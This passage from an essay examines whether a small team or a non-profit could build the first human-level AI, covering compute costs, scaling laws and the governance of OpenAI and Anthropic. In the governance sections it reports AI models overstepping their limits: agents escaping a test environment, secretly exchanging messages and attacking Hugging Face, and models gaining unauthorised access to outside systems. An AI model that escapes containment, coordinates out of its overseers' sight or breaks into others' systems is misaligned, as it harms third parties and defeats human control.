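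These 33 people, at an average of $130,000 a year each, would cost $4.3 million a year, or 86% of the budget. Computers and an office would add about $700,000, for a total of about $5 million a year, or $25 million over five years. He thought $10 million might be enough outside the United States. He expected the project to produce a machine with the abilities of a toddler, but allowed that it might take seven or eight years instead of five.

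Goertzel's history gave funders some reason to hesitate. His earlier company, Webmind, had employed 45 people on AGI research between 1998 and 2001, a larger team than he was now asking for. He also estimated that his colleagues had implemented about 40% of the design, the same figure he had given in the talk printed in 2007. He explained that Novamente had built the parts its customers could use, and that 40% of a brain does not have 40% of a brain's abilities. This explanation is reasonable, but outsiders could not tell from it whether the design was unsound or only lacked money.

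He had spoken to several people who respected the project and could have paid for all of it, but they were not confident enough that it would succeed. He concluded that he needed a demonstration as startling as Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, but such a demonstration would also be hard to build without serious funding. He hoped his existing modest funding might be enough to develop an AI toddler in a virtual world to the point where it impressed people.

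### Hanson's thousands of small insights

The economist Robin Hanson argued with Yudkowsky about small teams in blog posts in late 2008, which the institute later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself very quickly. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that uses its tools to make better tools, keeps the improvements to itself, and emerges only when it can take over most industries. He asked what would persuade a venture capitalist that this plan had even a tiny chance.

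Hanson thought Douglas Engelbart had come closest to testing whether a small team could pull far ahead by improving its own tools. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If a few key insights were enough, his team should have pulled far ahead. Instead it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

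Yudkowsky replied that the important thing was how quickly a competitor's output improved its own abilities. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. A better computer mouse makes an engineer slightly more productive, whereas an AI that was better at designing AI could immediately start on its successor.

One failed team is weak evidence for a general rule, and Hanson was mainly arguing about how far ahead a small team could get. A small team could still be first by adding the last of the thousands of insights, but only if it could copy the others, and its rivals would be close behind. Hanson also wrote that competitors' results differ more when quality depends on a few crucial choices and less when information leaks. Both conditions have applied in AI, since the transformer was a crucial choice and Google published it.

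More recent experiments give Hanson some support. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small language models that combined the public methods and public data of different years from 2019 to 2025, and measured how much less computing a model needed to reach the same results. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Collecting and filtering text is mostly gradual work by many people, and a lone architect has no particular advantage in it. But the experiments could not measure the effect of the largest insight, the transformer, because it dates from 2017, before the period they covered.

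### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, found by experiment, that relates the computing power spent on training a model to the quality of the result. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known examples for language models. They measured the loss, which is lower the better a model predicts text. As long as neither the amount of data nor the size of the model held it back, the loss depended on the number of calculations, C, roughly as

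loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times as much computing therefore cut the loss by about 11%. Small reductions in loss went along with large gains in what models could do, and the curve was smooth enough to extrapolate. A company with a scaling law could estimate how much more computing would improve its model before it spent the money, whereas nobody could have told Goertzel's potential backers how much better his system would become for another $10 million.

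Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured ability more directly. They combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale, on which GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. They then used the formula

ability = k ln F + b

where F is the number of calculations in training, k is the return on extra computing and b is the quality of the methods. Their average value for k is 0.168, so ten times the computing adds about 0.39 to a model's ability.

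The best models improved by 0.55 a year. Better methods supplied about 0.30 of this, and extra computing the rest. At these rates, a laboratory that never improved its methods would have had to multiply its computing by about 26 every year to keep up. A laboratory whose methods improved as fast as everyone else's still had to multiply its computing by about 4.5. Universities and small companies found it so hard to stay at the frontier because, even if they copied the methods, they needed a budget that kept growing.

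### What the frontier costs

Actual growth has been close to that figure. Our World in Data, using a database from the research group Epoch AI, finds that the computing used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest estimate, at about 9.4 × 10^26 calculations. OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google trained the seven models with the highest estimates. This ranking is incomplete because about half of the notable models, including many of the newest leading ones, have no estimate.

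The rental price of chips gives a rough estimate of what such training runs cost. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, a run of 10^26 calculations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. At the same rate, GPT-6 Astra's run would cost about $1.3 billion, or 52 times Goertzel's five-year budget. The dollar cost grows more slowly than the number of calculations because chips keep getting better.

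The final training run is only a small part of what a leading laboratory spends on computing. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. At that rate, it spends $25 million in about six hours. The total covers experiments and serving customers as well as training. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year.

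The data centres cost even more to build. In June 2026 a group including the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone was seeking about $35 billion to give Anthropic more than 1 gigawatt of computing, according to Tech Times' *Anthropic AI Safety Warning Meets $35B Compute Deal* (2026). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the power capacity of the world's AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts, about what New York State uses at its peak. At $35 billion a gigawatt, rebuilding all of that capacity would cost around $1 trillion.

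In September, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put the computing commitments of the two largest start-ups at $517 billion for Anthropic and $750 billion for OpenAI. Anthropic's filing two months later listed a total of $900.9 billion, which also covers other purchases and leases.

*Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) concludes from Anthropic's case that a lack of finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more computing power at the frontier. That conclusion applies to companies with billions of dollars in sales, and a new team with a promising design could not borrow on the same terms.

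### Who builds the leading models

Companies produced 87 (91.6%) of the 95 notable AI models that Stanford HAI counts for 2025, using Epoch AI's data. Universities produced one alone and another five with companies, and other organisations produced the remaining two. The count does not list governments separately, so any government model would be among those two, and a secret one would not appear at all.

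OpenAI produced the most, with 19, followed by Google with 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba with 11. Between 2014 and 2025 Google produced 191 notable models, while Stanford and Tsinghua, the leading universities, produced 26 each. These figures somewhat exaggerate the companies' lead, because Epoch AI picks the models by hand, partly for their importance, and a company that sells models has a reason to release several versions a year. Even so, a sector that produced only one of 95 models is clearly not competing to build the most capable model.

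Anthropic leads in December 2026, with OpenAI close behind. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's loss curves in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in response to OpenAI's release of its own in November. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the post, also reports that Anthropic's best released model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 179.4 on an index that combines many tests, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4.

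The comparison is slightly biased towards Anthropic, which tested its own models in their best internal set-up and OpenAI's in the public one. However, in November 2026 the blogger nostalgebraist wrote in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running thread, that Anthropic had also taken the lead on Epoch AI's public version of the index. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before answering, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025.

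The 3-point lead is worth less than two months of progress, since Anthropic's best released models gained 9.5 points between June and November. Ho and colleagues found a similarly small gap in late 2025, when the ten best models were about four months apart.

Both companies also have better unreleased models. Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 in November, almost 7 points above Fable 5.2. The first human-level AI may therefore exist inside a company for some time before anybody outside can test it.

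### The case from efficiency

The best argument for small teams now is that size matters less than it used to. Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, wrote in December that outsiders overestimate how much computing power goes into its models, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train, and many took far fewer. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra is more than 9 × 10^26.

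"Most" leaves room for exceptions. In *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion of the announcement, Vladimir Nesov replied that the largest Claude models, including Fable, may have used more. The figure is still impressive because it reportedly includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results.

Kaplan's explanation is that better algorithms produced most of the recent gains in ability. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 calculations in one training run. OpenAI's earlier models show how a change of method can improve a model more than a larger investment in basic training. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3, a reasoning model, with a lower loss (0.876 against 0.902). But o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's index and GPT-4.5 only 137, because o3 had much more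 reinforcement learning.

At the prices assumed above, a run of just under 10^26 calculations would cost less than $140 million. Many start-ups could raise that, and so could a government or a rich donor. Goertzel's $25 million would pay for about 1.8 × 10^25 calculations, which may be more than some of the smaller Claude models needed. But to build one, his team would also have needed Anthropic's methods and data. Anthropic has not published which new algorithms it used or how much each contributed.

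### How quickly a fixed ability becomes cheaper

Ho and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. The number of calculations needed after t years is then

F(t) = F(0) / 6^t

The computing needed to match a given model halves every 4.6 months and falls tenfold in about 15 months. This estimate is very uncertain because it depends on k, and the three families of Llama models used to measure k imply annual gains of 4, 5 and 20 times. The full range runs from no gain to 50 times. The table shows the cost of matching a model that originally took $1 billion of computing, if the price of each calculation stays the same.

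| Time since the original | Fourfold gain a year | Sixfold gain a year | Twentyfold gain a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $250 million | $167 million | $50 million |
| 2 years | $63 million | $28 million | $2.5 million |
| 3 years | $16 million | $4.6 million | $125,000 |

At the central estimate, a project with Goertzel's budget could match the billion-dollar model after a little over two years. Cheaper chips would shorten that time.

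The gains may have sped up since the study. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The companies' test scores have not accelerated as much, according to 机器之心, so this doesn't mean that abilities are now becoming cheaper seven times faster.

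### Why followers catch up without coming first

Efficiency gains make yesterday's best model cheap to reproduce, but the leader can use the same gains to build a better one. In Ho and colleagues' formula, better methods raise b for every laboratory that has them, but the laboratory with more computing still has a larger F. A rival with equally good methods but a tenth of the leader's computing builds a model that scores 0.39 lower. At the frontier's usual rate of progress, the rival takes about eight months to reach the leader's present level.

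The rival can make up the difference only with better methods. With a tenth of the leader's computing power, it would need methods ten times as efficient to match the leader. At a sixfold improvement in efficiency each year, its research would have to be 15 months ahead of the leader's.

| Rival's computing | Delay with equally good methods | Lead in methods needed to draw level |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the leader's | 8 months | 15 months |
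| A hundredth | 17 months | 31 months |
| A thousandth | 25 months | 46 months |

The delays stay constant only if the rival's computing power grows as fast as the leader's. A team with a fixed amount of computing power gains about 0.30 a year from better methods while the frontier gains 0.55, so the team falls further behind even though its models keep improving.

Wilson's mad genius would therefore need an insight worth several years of everyone else's research. This is possible, since the formula doesn't limit how much one idea can raise b, and SSI's investors are in effect betting on something like this. The team would also have to keep the idea secret, or a leader with a hundred times as much computing power could use it and pull ahead again.

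Testing such an idea may also be expensive. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help little in small training runs but much more in large ones. In his invented example, a method saves 10% in a run of 10^20 calculations but makes a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. A small team could try such a method, see almost no benefit and drop it.

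Patel and Han's results fit this pattern. If the gains from data and model design multiply, they come to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year, much less than the sixfold estimate. Patel and Han trained their models with at most 10^19 calculations, ten million times fewer than 10^26. They also used only public methods and different tests, so the difference may not be due to scale alone.

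### Starting from an open-weight model

A small team does not have to pay for the basic training if it can start from somebody else's model. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and some developers publish them for anyone to download. According to Stanford HAI, this was the second most common way of releasing a notable model in 2025, after selling access online. In December 2026 Alibaba released the first open-weight model in its Qwen4 series, which runs on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, 自由時報 reported.

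Reinforcement learning makes this route more promising. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their index scores rose from 130 to 140.5, so most of the improvement came after the basic training. A team with a better method of reinforcement learning could download a strong model and get similar gains. It would still need tasks for the model to practise on, and Anthropic uses thousands of sets of such tasks.

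Small models can also do surprisingly well. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, trained OLMo 3.1 Think on carefully selected data. Stanford HAI reports that the model matches xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with nearly ninety times fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. However, human-level AI would have to match people on virtually all cognitive tasks, which is a much higher standard.

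Outsiders also get open weights late. The company that trains a model has it first, can keep improving it in private, and decides whether to publish it. A company that believed it had a human-level AI would have strong commercial reasons not to release the weights. The weights also do not include instructions for training the next model, and developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. A small team could build the first human-level AI from open weights only if a published model was already close to human level and the team found the missing improvement before the model's developer did.

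### The computing that research needs

Kaplan also wrote that computing is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research. This can be true even as training runs get cheaper, because a laboratory has to discover better methods before it can use them. It uses computing to test many ideas that fail and to produce artificial training data. Even at $140 million, one training run would have cost about 1.4% of what Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026. A rival can avoid much of the cost of finding a method by copying it, but has to wait until the laboratory has found it.

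Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes research as a combination of people who have ideas and computers that test them. He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

speed of progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

The exponents are assumptions, but they let us compare two teams. If one had the same labour as the other but a hundredth of the computing, it would progress about one-eighth as fast. To keep up, it would need about 43 times as many equally good researchers. Goertzel's plan of 33 people and a modest set of computers would have too few people to make up for the lack of machines.

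Tadepalli applies the model to Anthropic. METR, an evaluation group, believes that Anthropic's research has accelerated over the past year and attributes 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would also have increased its research computing to make use of that help, and that allowing for this brings AI's share below half.

AI agents can make a small team more productive, because one programmer can now direct many of them. McCandlish expects AI to take over more of the search for better algorithms, which could speed up progress even without much larger training runs. But agents run on the same kinds of chips as experiments, so a laboratory with more computing can also run more agents. If agents did all the research, and their number rose in proportion to computing, the two exponents would add up to 1. A team with a hundredth of the computing would then make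 progress a hundredth as fast, unless it had better agents or better ideas to give them.

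## Non-profit structures and the need for capital

A team that needs more computers can buy them with donations, loans or investment, but its legal form limits which of these it can seek. A non-profit cannot sell shares to investors, because a share is a right to part of the surplus, and the non-distribution constraint forbids a non-profit from paying out its surplus. It may earn more than it spends and pay its staff good salaries, but it must use whatever is left for its stated purpose.

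### Trust and capital

In 1980 the legal scholar Henry Hansmann explained why anyone would accept such a rule. Some customers cannot check whether they got what they paid for, so a company's owners can deliver less and keep the difference, a problem he called contract failure. *Assessing the "Contract Failure" Explanation for Nonprofit Organizations and Their Tax-Exempt Status* gives as examples famine relief in a foreign country, which the donor never sees, and nursing care, which is hard to judge. Managers who cannot legally keep what they save have less reason to cheat. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, a recent law review article, still describes his explanation as the leading economic theory.

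Work towards a safe AI that benefits everybody is even harder for a donor to check than famine relief. Someone who gives $1 million probably cannot judge the research and may wait decades to learn whether it helped. By Hansmann's reasoning, that donor should prefer a non-profit.

*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) disputes this theory. It finds that non-profits are not generally more trustworthy than for-profit firms, and rejects the usual comparison of how much their managers would personally gain by cheating. Managers can also want fame, a larger budget or the distinction of being first, and a rule against distributing surplus does not restrain these motives. They may well be stronger than greed among people trying to build human-level AI.

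The same rule prevents a non-profit from raising money from equity investors, the usual source of funding for risky projects. A company with a 5% chance of earning $10 billion can sell part of that chance to investors. A non-profit with the same chance has to rely on donations, revenue and debt. Its donors must be willing to lose everything they give, and revenue comes only after it has built something that people want. A lender gets the same interest whether the project earns $10 billion or just enough to repay the loan, so no sensible bank would lend against a 5% chance. Hansmann defended the tax exemption of non-profits partly as compensation for this handicap, but a laboratory with no profits to tax gains little from the exemption.

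### The case for a non-profit

The argument that a non-profit could still be first runs:

Premise 1: Investors make a company chase products and early returns, which slows its work on human-level AI.

Premise 2: A non-profit owes investors nothing, so it can work directly on the goal for as long as necessary.

Premise 3: The best researchers would rather work for the public good than for shareholders.

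Conclusion: A non-profit is likely to build human-level AI first.

The conclusion also depends on the non-profit being able to pay for the work. In the early 2000s this seemed a small assumption, because many people expected a few clever programmers to be enough.

### The Singularity Institute's four months

The Singularity Institute had trouble paying for even one researcher. Two of its founders, Brian and Sabine Atkins, had supported Yudkowsky's research fellowship with $24,000 a year and rent-free housing. In November 2002 they announced that personal financial problems had forced them to stop. Another donor covered four more months. *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship* (Yudkowsky, 2002) estimated that replacing both the money and the housing would take about $32,000 a year. If nobody offered it, Yudkowsky would live on his savings and then look for a job that left him some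 energy for the research. He said he would consider that a failure, because nobody could realistically do the work part-time.

Although the institute had no investors and no deadline for a return, its investment horizon was in practice four months. A venture fund would normally give a start-up more than twice as long before expecting to hear about its next funding round.

Yudkowsky did not expect the large foundations to help. He thought their interests were too narrow, their decisions too slow, and their committee members "afraid of looking foolish to each other". Computer scientists soon made a similar complaint about government grant reviewers. He thought help was more likely to come from a rich individual or a small foundation whose founder could decide alone, and Peter Thiel did become one of the institute's main donors a few years later.

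The institute raised more money but did not become a builder of AI. By the time it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013, it was working on the mathematics of making an advanced AI safe, and in 2024 it put public policy and persuasion ahead of research. Its leaders now want to stop anyone from building an AI smarter than people until somebody knows how to control it. They changed course because they had come to think the original plan was dangerous, and they had no shareholders to object. Premise 2 overlooks the possibility that an organisation free to pursue a goal for decades may decide that the goal is a mistake.

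### OpenAI as a charity, 2015 to 2018

OpenAI is a much better test because it started with famous researchers and rich donors. OpenAI (2015) wrote in its founding statement that freedom from financial obligations would let it focus on doing good. It wanted a leading research institution to put everyone's interests ahead of its own when human-level AI came within reach, and hoped this goal would matter most to "the best in the field". It promised to share any patents and to encourage its researchers to publish.

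Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Peter Thiel, Amazon's cloud division and others committed $1 billion to OpenAI, forty times what Ben Goertzel had wanted for his five-year project. OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that over the next few years.

OpenAI (2024) explained that its founders had thought in 2015 that progress depended more on key ideas from top researchers than on supercomputers. Wilson had believed something similar in 2005, but OpenAI could afford to hire several top researchers. It received $137 million in cash donations, about 14% of what its backers had announced. Microsoft and Google each gave at least $50 million in computing credits and discounts, and Amazon gave $1.8 million.

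The founders then came to think that they needed more computing power, because their most striking results came from the systems that used the most of it, and large language models looked like a promising route to AGI. In 2019 they estimated that they would need about $10 billion to build AGI, 73 times what donors had given in cash. That estimate was far too low. OpenAI's adjusted costs in the third quarter of 2026 alone were about twice that amount.

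OpenAI published this history while it was trying to justify becoming a more ordinary company, so it had a reason to stress the limits of donations. It may also have given up on donors early. But no donor has since paid for a frontier laboratory, and several people who could afford to, including Musk, started or invested in companies instead.

### Capped profit

In March 2019 OpenAI set up OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company controlled by the non-profit's board (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed multiple of their stake, and everything above that would go to the non-profit. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment.

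The founders tried to keep investors out of the important decisions. Only a minority of the board could hold a financial stake, and only directors without one could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Every investor signed an agreement accepting that the mission came first, even if it cost them their whole stake.

A cap affects which investors will join. Suppose that investors receive the full multiple k if the project succeeds after T years, and nothing if it fails. If they discount at a yearly rate r, they should invest only if the chance of success, p, satisfies

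p > (1 + r)^T / k

The table compares the first investors' cap with a lower one, chosen for illustration.

| Wait and discount rate | Chance needed with a cap of 100 times | Chance needed with a cap of 20 times |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years at 10% | 1.6% | 8.1% |
| 5 years at 30% | 3.7% | 18.6% |
| 10 years at 10% | 2.6% | 13.0% |
| 10 years at 30% | 13.8% | 68.9% |

The first cap on investors' returns should have deterred few investors who had any confidence in OpenAI. But OpenAI expected to lower the cap in later rounds as it made progress. That works only if investors' confidence rises as fast as the cap falls, and OpenAI needed the most money in those later rounds.

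The new structure's first funding round raised more than $100 million, nearly as much as all the cash donations, and Microsoft then invested $1 billion. The structure also let OpenAI offer employees something like shares, which a charity cannot do but rival laboratories could.

OpenAI wrote at the time that it would focus on research, not commercial products, and that it hoped to work out how to make a return only after it had created a safe AGI. By 2020 it had to show that its technology could earn money before it could raise more, so it built its first product, the sort of interim product that Yudkowsky had warned about. The freedom described in Premise 2 lasted about a year after investors arrived.

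### November 2023

In November 2023 the non-profit's board used its most important power when it fired Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

OpenAI's board had the legal right to fire Sam Altman, but its attempt failed because the company depended on staff who could leave, and Microsoft had the money to hire them and the computers they needed. A board with legal control of a company may still be unable to do something that most of the staff and the largest investor oppose.

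Premise 3 looks more doubtful after this episode. The chance of a large return helped OpenAI attract its researchers, but it also gave them a financial reason to side with Altman against the charity's directors. Many probably just trusted him more, since the directors never explained their decision in much detail.

### The 2025 recapitalisation

By the end of 2024, OpenAI thought it needed more capital than its capped-profit structure could raise. It wrote that investors wanted to back it but, at this scale, needed "conventional equity". It proposed to turn the company into a public benefit corporation that would run the whole business. The non-profit would have become rich but lost control of the company, and would have pursued charitable projects in fields such as health, education and science.

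The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, negotiated with OpenAI for nearly a year. The final arrangement, which OpenAI announced on 28 October 2025, kept the non-profit in charge and renamed it the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the ownership stakes and puts the Foundation's at about $130 billion. The other values in the table follow from these figures.

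| Owner | Stake in October 2025 | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26%, plus a warrant | $130 billion |
| Microsoft | About 27% | $135 billion |
| Current and former employees, and other investors | 47% | $235 billion |

The warrant is a right to receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The Foundation also appoints all the company's directors and can remove them at any time. According to Not For Private Gain, a campaign by critics of the restructuring, the directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders in decisions about safety and security, and the Foundation can halt a model's release.

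The old caps disappeared, and people disagree about whether the Foundation got a fair price for them. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Mowshowitz compared the outcome to talking a mugger down from taking all your money to taking half, though he admitted it was far better for the non-profit than the original plan.

A simple calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Let V be everything that OpenAI eventually pays out, and C the total that investors and employees could have received under their caps. Under the old rules, the non-profit would have got V − C, or nothing if V was smaller than C. Under the new ones it gets about 0.26V, leaving aside the warrant and any new shares that dilute its stake. The old rules were therefore better for the non-profit if

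V > C / 0.74

or about 1.35 times C. If the caps came to $1 trillion and OpenAI paid out $10 trillion, the non-profit would have received $9 trillion under the old rules and would receive $2.6 trillion under the new ones. If OpenAI paid out only $1 trillion, it would have received nothing before and would receive $260 billion now.

So the non-profit gave up most of what it would gain if OpenAI built an enormously valuable AGI, which is the case OpenAI was founded for. The counterargument is that a company under the old rules could not have raised enough money to build AGI, so its value would have been small. Investors' complaints support this, though those investors stood to gain from the change.

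Critics also noticed that the mission in OpenAI's latest tax filing no longer included the word "safely" (Fortune, 2026). This is weak evidence that OpenAI's attitude to safety has changed, because OpenAI had used almost the same short wording since 2019.

### The Musk lawsuit and the postponed listing

Musk asked the courts to decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. He had given it $38 million in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), and he accused Altman and another executive of turning it into a money-making business behind his back. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a jury in Oakland took two hours to find that he had sued too late. The judge accepted the jury's advisory verdict.

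Fortune (2026) noted that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original non-profit structure. Whether the three-year limit for suing had passed depended on when any breach had happened. According to the Daily Journal, OpenAI argued that the three years had started long ago, because Musk's direct donations ended in 2017 and the for-profit company dated from 2019. Musk said that the breach was complete only in 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion and the profit caps were removed.

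OpenAI's lawyers also told the court that the company had needed to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, The Decoder (2026) reported. Musk said he would appeal. His companies have a second case against OpenAI, which a Texas jury will hear in March 2027, but it is about competition between chatbots, not the charity, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026).

OpenAI has not yet sold shares to the public. In September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, and The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) reported that the company was putting safety first. By December it expected to list in the first half of 2027. It was also trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, down from the $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more that it had hoped for in September. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027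 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) says that it cut both figures because investors were less interested than it had expected. Safety may have been a real reason to wait, but weak demand from investors would also have been a good commercial reason.

### Whether the Foundation controls the company

The best evidence that the Foundation's powers matter came out at Musk's trial. Zico Kolter, who chairs its Safety and Security Committee, testified that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said nobody had resisted. The company would presumably have released some models sooner without the committee, though the length of the delays is not public.

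Not For Private Gain (2026) credited OpenAI with this in its review of the arrangement's first ten months, but doubted that the committee could supervise such a large company. The committee's members work part-time, and the campaign found no public sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help them. Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the company and the Foundation, told the court that the non-profit was a "grantmaking organization". In January 2026, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the board of the company they supervise (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2026).

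An accident in 2026 put the system under strain. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 of them took part in the attack. On 27 June OpenAI's staff had connected suspicious activity to the tests but advised that there was no need to stop. Nobody outside the company knows whether they had told the committee. The campaigners wanted the restructuring blocked or changed, so they are not neutral, but their account of the accident relies largely on OpenAI's own disclosures.

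The Foundation could in theory build human-level AI itself. It is the largest non-profit in the United States, and $130 billion would pay for more than three years of computing at the rate Anthropic was buying it in the third quarter of 2026. But its wealth is mostly shares in OpenAI, and it has other plans for the money. In *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), Taylor announced an initial $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and protecting society against the risks of AI.

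### Anthropic's public benefit corporation and trust

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation, so it has always been able to sell ordinary shares. Its directors must balance profit against a public purpose, but the board decides how (Ebrahim 2026). Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue directors for getting the balance wrong, and they have little reason to sue over too much profit. This structure therefore does more to allow directors to give up profit than to make them do so.

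Anthropic added a second safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company said in 2023 that the trustees have no financial stake and would gain the power to choose a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent.

Anthropic's trust has weaker powers than the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints every OpenAI director, but it is more independent financially because its trustees gain nothing from a higher share price. The Foundation becomes richer when OpenAI's shares rise, which could make its directors reluctant to slow the company down.

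Neither safeguard seems to have put investors off, since Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed in November. That casts some doubt on OpenAI's claim that investors on this scale would accept only a conventional structure. They seem to have disliked the limit on their returns, and Anthropic never imposed one.

### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The delay was mainly to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no accident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very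 substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The numbers partly support his claim. At Anthropic's recent pace, six weeks without progress would mean forgoing about 2.6 points on its index, equal to most of its 3-point lead over OpenAI. The actual loss is probably smaller because Anthropic can keep improving the models it already has. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety and related projects.

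This is evidence that a company with commercial rivals will accept a delay for the sake of safety, but much weaker evidence that the company's legal structure caused it to do so. Amodei presented the delay as Anthropic's own choice, and a chief executive with his views might have made the same choice at an ordinary corporation, whose directors also have wide freedom to postpone a project. Better security also has commercial value, because a thief who copied the weights would get the benefit of Anthropic's research for free.

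Altman said that the Hugging Face attack had also forced OpenAI to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI was responding to an accident, and Amodei said that Anthropic was not. But by the end of July Anthropic had disclosed accidents too, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, as Not For Private Gain noted. A charity controls OpenAI but not Anthropic, yet both companies had accidents and later slowed down, so these cases give little sign that legal structure determined conduct.

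Voluntary delays are also hard to rely on. When Anthropic slowed some of its work earlier in the year, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of one-off decisions. If Anthropic's structure made delays predictable, its chances of being first would be lower, but forecasters can't estimate from one six-week delay how often it will delay work or for how long.

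### Whether OpenAI would count as a non-profit

If OpenAI builds the first human-level AI, supporters of non-profits would have some grounds to claim that they were right, because the non-profit OpenAI Foundation controls the company by appointing its directors. But Altman's return in 2023 showed that the board's legal power had practical limits, and most of the Foundation's current directors also sit on the company's board.

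The argument for expecting a non-profit to build human-level AI first was that it would get ahead because it owed investors nothing and did not have to sell products. OpenAI gave up the first advantage in 2019 and the second in 2020, because it believed that it would otherwise fall behind. Investors and customers have paid for almost everything since. If OpenAI built human-level AI first, that would therefore count as a company's success when judging this argument, even if a charity had the final say over what to do with the AI.

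The non-profit form helped at the start. It gave OpenAI a purpose that appealed to researchers whom Google could easily have hired, and about three years to find an approach worth investing in. Jeff Hawkins's neuroscience institute had helped Numenta in a similar way. As with universities in the model by Aghion and colleagues, donors were useful while the work was cheap and the payoff was remote, and a company took over once the work became expensive and investors could see a return.

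Non-profit control could also make OpenAI less likely to come first. In its Charter, which the 2025 agreement required it to keep, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI before it does. OpenAI has said little about how it would decide that a project was close enough. To keep the promise, it would have to ask investors who had paid for a trillion-dollar company to help a rival build AGI first.

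## Governments as builders, funders or owners

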